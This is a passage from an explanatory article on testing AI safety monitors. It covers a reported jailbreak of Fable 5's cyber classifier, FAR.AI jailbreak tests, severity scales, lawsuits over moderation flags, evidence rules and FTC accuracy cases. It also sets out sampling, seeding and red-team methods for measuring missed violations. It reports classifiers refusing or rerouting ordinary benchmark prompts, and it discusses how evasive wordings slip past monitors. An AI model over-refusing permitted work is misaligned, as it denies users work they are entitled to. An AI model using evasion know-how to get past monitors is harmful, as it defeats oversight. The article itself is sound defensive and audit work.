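The second piece of evidence is Anthropic's report that researchers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment covers more than one technique, and they did not work for Anthropic. But Anthropic gives no success rates, testing hours or methods, so outsiders can't tell which techniques the researchers tried.

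CAISI's verdict also applied to both versions, including the one the government had suspended, so it can't show that the new classifier made the difference. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) mentions only the tests of the new safeguards, and readers could easily conclude that the new safeguards had passed where the old ones failed.

The new classifier raised extra false alarms on ordinary coding and debugging. This is indirect evidence that it learned something broader than Amazon's exact wording, since a classifier that recognised only that wording would rarely have flagged other programmers' requests. But the false alarms don't show that it catches more requests hidden in other ways, such as in a foreign language or a role-play.

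Retaining customer data for 30 days let Anthropic's staff search for techniques the classifier missed, but only the results of such a search would show how many there were.

A test later in the summer by FAR.AI, an outside research nonprofit, gives more direct evidence about other techniques. FAR.AI built attacks from more than 60 published techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, compared with 448 for Grok 4.5. Since none of the 1,000 random combinations was universal against Fable 5, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would be. However, FAR.AI counted an attack as universal only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so a narrow bypass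 like the one Amazon reported would not have counted.

### The safety margin

Anthropic called the Amazon bypass a borderline case because it reached only the "safety margin", the company's term for requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A larger margin can also weaken a jailbreak. Suppose a trick lowers every request's score by 0.25. An ordinary security question that scores 0.45 falls to 0.20, while a request for malicious software that scores 0.90 falls to 0.65. A threshold of 0.70 would let both through, but a threshold of 0.30 would let through only the security question. Real tricks don't lower all scores equally, though, and one that makes a request for malicious software look like a cookery question would get past a margin of almost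 any size.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
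| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

These categories make false alarms harder to count. If the classifier blocks a harmless scan of a public website, it is working as configured, even though the customer has broken no rule. A company could report that flag as either correct or a false alarm, so an auditor should ask which standard the reviewers used.

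The line between the two dual-use categories also changes over time. Anthropic wants to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. A request could therefore be a violation in June but acceptable in December if a competitor released a better model in between. The distinction is also hard for the classifier to make, because a request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. Anyone who relabels old traffic should use the line that applied on the date of the request.

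### Grading a bypass

The dispute over Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The July draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

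An assessor scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The sum gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise if they think it understates the danger but can't lower. If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

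If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the first score would presumably be zero, because other models could do the same things. The other scores would then be irrelevant, even though "fix this code" is about as easy to find and use as a technique can be. If the government believed that the bypass gave attackers even a little more than they already had, the assessor would go on to the other three questions, and the ease of use could raise the level considerably. The scale would have made clear that both sides needed to test whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, though it wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

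The comparison with existing tools also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it now scores zero because every scanner detects it. This scoring makes sense for judging what a single jailbreak adds. But if several companies release models that can all find dangerous flaws, each company can cite the others' models and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers as a group have gained a great deal.

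In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, published a similar scale as version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that assessors score each of four factors from 0 to 3 and combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain still needs attention, but ordinary procedures are enough. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists the same four factors. CNAS had proposed a slightly different set in June.

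| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Not separate |
| How easily can someone get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
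| Does it work in long conversations and for agents? | Not separate | Not separate | Depth |

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. All of these scales grade bypasses that somebody has already found, so a regulator shouldn't treat a rating as a measure of the monitor itself. A company with ten low ratings may have a good monitor or may have had unambitious testers.

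### Flags as proof of knowledge

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 with scores above 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that no safeguard ended the conversations.

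The family uses the flags to argue that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Adam was in danger. The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate to support that argument. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages at random, a user would have to send about 377,000 of them to collect 377 flags. False alarms cluster, for instance when a student writes about a tragic novel, but a large and growing number of flags on one account is still a good reason for somebody to review it.

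The argument could be weaker if somebody obtained these scores after the conversations by running the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, rather than OpenAI's system producing them at the time. Those scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it had on record. The argument could also be weaker if nobody read the flags, because a score in a database doesn't prove that any employee knew about it. A court might still find that a company should have acted on warnings from a system it built to produce them.

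The complaint also alleges that the moderation system rated the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% risk of self-harm, although the photograph showed the means of his death. The family can therefore use the monitor's correct flags as evidence that the company knew of the risk, and this error as evidence that the product was defective.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Adam broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. If the flags are genuine, the argument about terms of service could hurt OpenAI, because the same entries that show Adam breaking the rule would show that OpenAI's system had detected it and let him continue.

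More cases have followed, and some will probably raise the same question. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one state case against OpenAI concerns a man who killed his mother and himself, and that a California court consolidated it with a dozen others against the company. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit over the same deaths continue. That ruling was about whether the two suits could run in parallel, so it gives no guidance on how courts will treat flags.

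A company that flags less can still face this kind of claim. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit filed in October that accuses OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users. The family alleges that their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. The Raine plaintiffs rely on flags that they say existed, whereas this suit alleges that OpenAI had a working monitor and did nothing with it.

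### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died. OpenAI confirmed later that month that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators flagged it for misuse connected with violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI said it had considered doing so but decided the account didn't meet its threshold at the time, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the shooting.

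The classifier flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned the user, so the monitoring record would have passed an ordinary audit of whether the company acted on its flags. The criticism is about whether OpenAI should have warned someone outside the company, a decision the monitor wasn't built to make.

OpenAI also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. A ban applies only to an account, so the person who poses the danger can open another. In a compliance report, the first account would have counted as a violation found and stopped, but the second would not have counted until someone connected the two.

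The family of a girl wounded in the attack has sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that the company knew enough to warn the police. A serious difficulty for the claim is that very few of the accounts a company bans for violent content will belong to someone who goes on to kill, so reporting every ban would send the police many false alarms. But human reviewers had already read the conversations in this case, and the precision of a classifier's flags is weak evidence of how accurately informed reviewers could judge one account. To decide whether OpenAI knew enough, a court would need the reviewers' notes and the company's referral rule, as well as the flags.

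Some lawyers will advise companies to keep fewer records after cases like these. Keeping fewer records could reduce the evidence of what staff knew, but it would also remove the evidence that they looked carefully and had reasons for their decision. It may also be unlawful once a company expects a lawsuit or has a statutory duty to keep logs.

### Testing a classifier's verdict in court

The flags in the Raine case may matter even if many of them were wrong, because the family offers them to show what OpenAI knew. A company that offers its own log to show that violations were rare has a harder task, because the log supports that claim only if the classifier's labels were correct.

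In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the court, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider, including whether anyone has tested the method and its known or potential error rate.

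Suppose an expert testifies that hardly anyone got help with malicious software in June because the classifier flagged only a few dozen requests. The opposing lawyer would ask for the classifier's sensitivity. If the company has only a developer's score on public prompts, the method may be reliable in general, but the expert hasn't shown that it was applied reliably to June's traffic. Tests of the deployed version at the deployed threshold would address that, though they wouldn't fully answer the objection that some users were trying to evade the classifier.

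A company might try to avoid the problem by offering the log without an expert. Other federal rules let a party authenticate computer records with evidence, or a written certification, that the system produces accurate results. This works well for a log of when requests arrived, but a classifier's verdict of "not malicious" is a judgement that a human expert could make only after meeting the conditions in Rule 702.

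Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the four conditions of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same statement from a witness. It would exempt simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, but the exemption almost certainly wouldn't cover a safety classifier. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and on the normal timetable for federal rules it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

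Supporters of the rule worry that a party could present an AI system's conclusion without any witness for the other side to question. Critics object that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence, and that a special rule might encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert. The rule would make fairly little practical difference to a company with a monitor, because it would be sensible to have the monitor's error rates ready either way. State courts, including the one hearing the Raine case, follow their own rules of evidence, and a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation isn't bound by Rule 702.

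### Accuracy claims and the Federal Trade Commission

A company can also face legal action for advertising accuracy that its monitor can't support, even if no user was harmed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, has brought several cases over products that detect or recognise things. The three below ended in settlements, so the FTC's account of the facts remains an allegation.

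The case closest to one about a safety monitor is the FTC's 2025 action against Workado, which sold a classifier for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained the model to classify academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. Its complaint was essentially that Workado had advertised an accuracy figure for one kind of text to customers who would use the product on another. The order forbids Workado from making effectiveness claims without competent and reliable evidence.

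In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, whose scanners screen for weapons at the entrances to schools and stadiums. It alleged that Evolv exaggerated how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Staff made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If a seller quotes the detection rate at one setting and the false alarm rate at another, buyers can't get both rates at once.

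In 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision over claims about its facial recognition software. The company claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that the software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the training images came from only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for the bias claim. An average accuracy figure would not have supported the bias claim, since accuracy could still have been much lower for one group.

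The Commission's approach would apply naturally to claims about AI monitors, although these three products were not monitors of chat assistants. Tests of one reported technique could support Anthropic's claim that a classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. A business that builds on Fable 5 and tells its customers that the model blocks 99% of jailbreaks is making a much broader claim, which Anthropic's figure doesn't support.

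## How can a monitor be tested well enough to count as evidence?

A company that wants to rely on its monitor's record, in court or in advertising, has to find out how many violations the monitor misses in live traffic. It can have people read unflagged conversations, submit test violations, run a second detector, or pay outsiders to attack the monitor. None of these tests gives a full count, but together they can support a limited claim if the company states what each one measured.

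### Reading unflagged conversations

The most direct test is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the ten-million-conversation example, the monitor misses 100 violations, so about one unflagged conversation in 100,000 breaks the rule. If staff read a sample of 30,000, it has about a 74% chance of containing no violations.

Staff can still calculate a limit from a clean sample. If a share p of unflagged conversations were violations, the chance of drawing none in n conversations would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when:

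p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if the company reviews 30,000 unflagged conversations and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that violations make up no more than 0.01% of unflagged conversations, or about 1,000 a month. That limit is ten times the true number. Since the monitor caught 900 violations, its sensitivity could be as low as 47% on this evidence.

At five minutes per conversation, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 16 people. If 300,000 conversations were all clean, reading them would lower the limit to 100 misses, but a sample that large contains three violations on average. If staff found three, they would estimate 100 misses, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 290.

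Random review works even when many misses have the same cause. If one user repeats a successful wording 5,000 times, a random sample of 30,000 conversations will contain about 15 of those, no matter how low the classifier scored them.

The limit of 1,000 misses after a clean sample assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 1,250. Reviewers can also mistake harmless conversations for violations. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would report 30 violations in a sample that contained none, so a second person who doesn't know the first verdict should check each report.

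### Sampling near the threshold

Staff will find more misses per hour if they read more of the conversations that almost triggered a flag. They divide unflagged traffic into bands by score, read a random sample from each band, and scale up the results:

estimated misses = sum over all bands of N × k / n

For each band, N is the number of conversations, n is the number that staff read, and k is the number of violations they found.

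Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and 20,000 conversations scored between 0.50 and 0.75, including 60 of the 100 misses. If staff read half of these conversations, they will find about 30 violations and can estimate the total as 60, give or take 15. This estimate helps the company decide whether to lower the threshold to 0.50, which would catch those 60 violations but add nearly 20,000 false alarms.

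The other 20,000 reviews cover almost 10 million lower-scoring conversations, which contain the remaining 40 misses. Staff will almost certainly find none of them, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1,500 misses in that band alone. The company has learned much more about near misses, but its upper limit on total misses is higher than with simple random sampling.

Requests that evade the monitor usually fall in the low-scoring band, because the monitor lets low-scoring requests through. If 220 evasive requests all score 0.02, staff could read every conversation scored between 0.50 and 0.75 without finding any of them.

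A company can do better by using signals that are harder for an evader to control to choose which conversations to review, such as a run of earlier flags on the account or a separate topic filter. Suppose a topic filter labels 100,000 conversations as cybersecurity, and these include all 100 that the monitor missed. Reviewers who checked 30,000 of them at random would find about 30 misses, which would give an estimate of the total within about 30 of the truth. But an evader may disguise the topic too, so the company should still review some conversations from the rest of the traffic.

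Banks have used this kind of test on the software used to detect money laundering. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes how staff at U.S. Bank investigated some transactions that fell outside the limits for an alert. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and in some tests as many as 80%. The bank had capped alerts based on its staffing levels. Instead of hiring more people and lowering the thresholds, it stopped the tests and hid the caps from its regulator.

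When the bank later reanalysed just six months of old transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. Its parent company agreed to a penalty of $528 million in 2018. According to a complaint published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank employed only 32 investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets, and it never had its monitoring system independently validated. An auditor of an AI monitor should therefore ask for the results of tests the company abandoned, as well as those it completed.

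### Discarded documents in US litigation

American lawyers have long used a form of random review. Parties to a lawsuit have to hand over relevant documents, and they often use software to find them among millions. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II* defines an elusion test as a random sample of the documents that a party plans neither to produce nor to have a person review. The party can use the share of relevant documents in the sample to estimate how many it would fail to hand over.

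Lawyers often use this test alone to calculate recall, which can make a review look much better than it was. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other 4 million. In a sample of 2,000 unread documents, 40 were relevant, which implies 80,000 in all 4 million. Recall then seems to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

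However, this calculation is correct only if the reviewers made no mistakes. Samples of the documents they had read showed that only 225,000 of those marked relevant were actually relevant, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant too. True recall was therefore 225,000 out of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

The problem is real, although the article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. The article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which the elusion test gave a recall of 100%. A blind expert review of a random sample from the whole collection gave a recall of only 64%, because contract reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents.

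A company with an AI monitor can make the same mistake with flags that staff dismissed. In the earlier example, a manager closed 7,899 flags unread, and the report counted only 248 violations. If an elusion test counted the 100 unflagged violations exactly, the company would calculate that it had found 248 of 348 violations, or 71%, when it had found 248 of 1,000, or about 25%. To avoid this error, it has to sample dismissed flags as well as unflagged traffic.

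The most detailed model for such a test comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. If a party used software to exclude documents from review, its validation sample contains 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that a person rejected and 2,000 that nobody read. Staff mix them together, and a lawyer who knows the case labels each one without knowing which group it came from. The other side receives the results and any relevant documents that the first review missed, unless they are legally privileged.

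Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove it. The parties also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. A company could review its monitor's misses the same way, since one missed request for ransomware may matter more than ten for a prank program. According to ACEDS, courts in later cases about Uber and insulin prices also rejected elusion-only tests and required samples from all three piles.

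The sample sizes don't carry over to AI monitors, because relevant documents are far more common than violations. About 12% of the documents in the ACEDS example were relevant. A sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.02 violations on average, and finding none would still be consistent with about 15,000 misses. The people who wrote the emails in a lawsuit also can't reword them after learning how the software works, whereas a chat user can try again.

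Another advantage of litigation is that the opposing party has a strong reason to look for errors in the sample. A company that tests its own monitor usually has no such opponent.

### Seeded violations

Testers can learn a lot about a monitor's sensitivity from a small number of violations if they already know where those violations are. In the study of the food-ordering agent, the automated gate caught none of 23 defects that people had confirmed. Zhang and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate that the gate would catch at most 13% of such defects. A company can run the same kind of test by planting violations itself.

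In a seeded test, someone outside the monitoring team writes requests that clearly break the rule and sends them through ordinary accounts. The company counts how many the live monitor flags, then removes these test requests from its report on real users. If the monitor flags 180 of 200, its estimated sensitivity to that kind of request is 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Staff would have to read about 2 million randomly chosen conversations to find 200 real violations.

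The test covers the whole path of a request, so it can also reveal truncated conversations or blocks that fail in the API. If a seed has no log entry, some traffic is bypassing the log. The company can also put seeds in the review queue to measure how often staff recognise a violation, a rate it needs for random review.

Most of the effort goes into writing varied seeds and keeping them secret from the people who train the classifier. The testers also have to give their accounts a plausible history if the monitor uses past behaviour. After a test, the company should retire the seeds, since the next classifier may learn from them.

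The measured sensitivity applies only to violations like the seeds. The monitor in the earlier example caught 95% of ordinary violations but only 45% of evasive ones. If 20 of the 200 seeds were evasive, the test would show a sensitivity of 90%, even in the month when more evasion had lowered the real sensitivity to 75%.

Reporting the two kinds separately would let a reader recalculate the average for a different mix, but nobody knows the real mix without first finding the evasive requests. Testers also can't seed a wording that only its users know. A user who discovered such a wording could use it for a month while the seeded test continued to give 90%.

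### Counting with two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. A company can do something similar by running two detectors over the same traffic and having people confirm their flags. If A and B are the numbers of real violations that each detector caught, and overlap is the number that both caught, then:

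total violations ≈ (A × B) / overlap

We can estimate the total number of violations from the overlap between two detectors if the detectors miss violations independently. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, the monitor catches 900, and a second detector catches 800. With independent misses, we would expect both to catch the same 720 violations. Multiplying the two detectors' counts and dividing by the overlap gives 900 × 800 / 720, or 1,000.

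Now suppose the two detectors caught 780 of the same violations, because both have trouble with the same disguised requests. The formula gives a total of 923. The detectors caught 920 different violations between them, so the company would conclude that only about three had escaped both, when 80 actually had.

The estimate is wrong because the formula treats the 800 violations the second detector caught as a random sample of all violations. That sample contains too few of the requests that are hard for the monitor to detect. The monitor caught 780 of those 800, or 97.5%, but its real sensitivity is 90%.

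Two detectors are likely to share weaknesses if they learned from similar data or receive the same limited input. Zhang and colleagues found that their language model judge was better at catching problems within a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that became clear only across several messages. In one example, a customer asked two questions about caffeine and then asked to confirm an order, so the agent had to refer back to what it had proposed three turns earlier. A second judge that also scored one reply at a time would probably miss many of the same problems, and the two judges' agreement on those replies would make both look accurate.

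A company can reduce the problem by pairing detectors that work differently, such as an activation probe and a classifier that reads text. It could also use reports from users or outside researchers as the second source, though there may be too few reports for a precise estimate.

The main burden is human review of the second detector's flags, which could add around 900 hours of reading a month if it raises as many as the monitor in the example. Engineers can still study the 20 violations that only the second detector caught, since these are confirmed misses. But the company should report the estimated total of 923 as a probable minimum.

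### Terms for independent testers

None of these methods shows how long the monitor would withstand someone who keeps trying to get past it. Measuring that requires an adaptive test, and the result means little unless readers know the testers' budget, what access they had and their rule for when to stop.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer tests its safeguards. The developer hires people with proven skill at evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and excludes anyone with a financial reason to want the safeguards to pass, such as owning shares in the company. The testers have at least as much information and money as the attackers the developer is worried about. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' requests, except through the ordinary process for fixing weaknesses,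 because the safeguards might then learn to stop only those testers.

The testers work through a set of harmful requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). For each tester, the developer plots how many requests succeeded against the hours spent on evasion. This plot is more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

Account bans need separate treatment, because a tester who is constantly locked out will find fewer weaknesses. In the main test, the developer lets testers continue after a violation that would normally get them banned, but adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

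The company should fix the budget and stopping rule beforehand and report every test it starts. Otherwise it could repair the monitor after each successful attack, begin again, and publish only the last test, in which nobody succeeded. Even an honestly reported result can be weak evidence if there are few testers. If none of ten testers succeeds in 40 hours, up to 26% of equally skilled people might still succeed in that time, with 95% confidence. Thousands of failed attempts by those ten testers don't reduce that figure much, because the attempts are all based on the same ten people's ideas.

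Ten testers working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $40,000 before bonuses. The test can go out of date quickly if someone publishes a new technique, so Clymer and colleagues have the testers continue during deployment. The testers search the internet for new methods and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might.

Independent organisations had trouble getting this kind of access when they tried to measure Fable 5's abilities in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how Anthropic's classifiers refused some of their prompts and sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. About 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis's tests, and about 35% did on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

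How evaluators counted refusals could greatly change the result. Vals AI reported 93.18% accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. In Claude Code, evaluators had to search a separate log to see which model had answered.

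These organisations weren't trying to evade the monitor, but someone testing it would need to solve the same problems. The tester has to know which model answered and needs answers from an unguarded version for comparison. Mythos 5 might have provided those, but it wasn't publicly available. The monitor also has to stay the same during the test, but Anthropic could retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time.

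A tester may also refuse to send secret test material to the company. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. A contract could solve this by setting special retention terms. It could also give the tester permission to attack the system and guarantee that the company can't block publication of the results.

### New York's rules for bank monitoring

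A test is more likely to lead to repairs if someone senior has to answer for the result. Since 1 January 2017, a New York regulation called Part 504 has applied this approach to the software banks use to look for money laundering and for payments that US sanctions forbid. Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017) explains that each year the board or senior officers must certify that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance. KPMG's *Roadmap to certification* (2017) warns that the board or senior officers face significant risk if the certification relies on inaccurate data, a faulty system or a faulty assessment of that system.

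The regulation, reproduced by Justia, requires banks to test transaction monitoring end to end, before and after they put it into use. They must document what the system looks for, its thresholds and its assumptions, and keep checking whether these still make sense. They need controls to ensure that complete and accurate data reaches the system and that staff record and audit any changes to the system. If a bank finds a serious weakness, it must document the weakness and how it plans to fix it for the regulator to inspect.

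Most of these rules would suit an AI monitor. A company that followed them would have a record of why an engineer raised the threshold in May, what tests followed, and whether every conversation reached the classifier.

New York has also challenged certifications that it considered false. NYU's *NYDFS Issues Enforcement Action Against Industrial Bank of Korea* describes a $35 million settlement over repeated failures in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. The regulator had found the bank out of compliance with Part 504, but the bank still certified that it complied. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures* reports a $10 million settlement with another bank, whose alleged violations included an incorrect certification.

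However, Part 504 doesn't set a minimum sensitivity. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) explains that the final version requires a "reasonably designed" program, which must include the listed transaction monitoring features only where they apply. A signed certificate is therefore evidence that the bank has a testing process, but it doesn't show how much money laundering the software missed.

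The comparison with banks also has practical limits. U.S. Bank could rerun six months of old transactions through its software, but an AI company that deletes conversations after 30 days can't do that. Banks have examiners who visit and ask questions, while an AI company that certified its own monitor might have nobody to check the certificate until something went wrong.

### From test results to a bounded claim

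A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides one main claim into smaller claims that people can test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, while in a control case the developer relies on safeguards. An assistant that can write malicious software needs a control case, and its monitor will be an important safeguard in that case.

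The example by Clymer and colleagues aims to show that an assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from novice attackers above a set limit. They assume that safeguards reduce harm by costing attackers time, and calculate expected annual harm as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts each year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer estimates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

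Results from the testers change p(t). Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and could get three a day from an unguarded model, so the work would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. How much this reduces harm depends on how many attackers would give up before then, which experts have to estimate. The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and expert judgement is the only evidence for several of the smaller claims.

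The argument also accounts for the possibility that the safeguards fail later. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that could repair the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. They acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary and that this approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests, which may include some malicious software.

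A company can use the same structure for a claim about compliance. The company in the malicious-software example can't do this for June because it has deleted most of that month's conversations, but it could prepare for November. Suppose it handles five million conversations that month, none of the planned tests finds a serious problem, and it makes the following claim.

| Part of the claim for November | Evidence | What would void it |
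|---|---|---|
| One version of the monitor checked every conversation at one threshold | Complete log, hashes held by an outside party, a separate count of requests | A gap in the log, or a change of settings |
| It caught at least about 92% of violations in the styles tested | 285 of 300 seeds caught | The monitoring team had the seeds in advance |
| No more than about 500 unflagged conversations broke the rule | No violations in 30,000 random reviews | Reviewers failed to recognise planted violations, or some traffic was missing from the sample |
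| At most about a quarter of people as skilled as the testers could evade it in 40 hours | Ten independent testers all failed | The company banned testers, ended the test early or left out a result |
| The company repairs any known bypass within a week | Dated reports and repairs | A repair took longer |

The three statistical limits each have 95% confidence, so the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%. The company should also retest if a drift alarm shows that scores have changed, because the seeds may no longer resemble what users send.

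Frequent updates make the first row hard to satisfy. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, so a claim about one version would expire in a day. A company that updates this often could base its claim on the update process instead, if every new version passes the same tests before release and the company reports the dates of all changes.

Suppose a researcher reports in January a wording that evades the monitor in ten minutes, and engineers confirm it already worked in November. The company should withdraw the claim about skilled testers, because anyone who knew that wording could have evaded the monitor much faster than the test suggested. The result for seeds still applies to the styles tested, but it's less useful now that people know of a style outside them. The limit of 500 can still hold if reviewers would have recognised the disguised requests,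 because they chose conversations at random, not by the classifier's scores.
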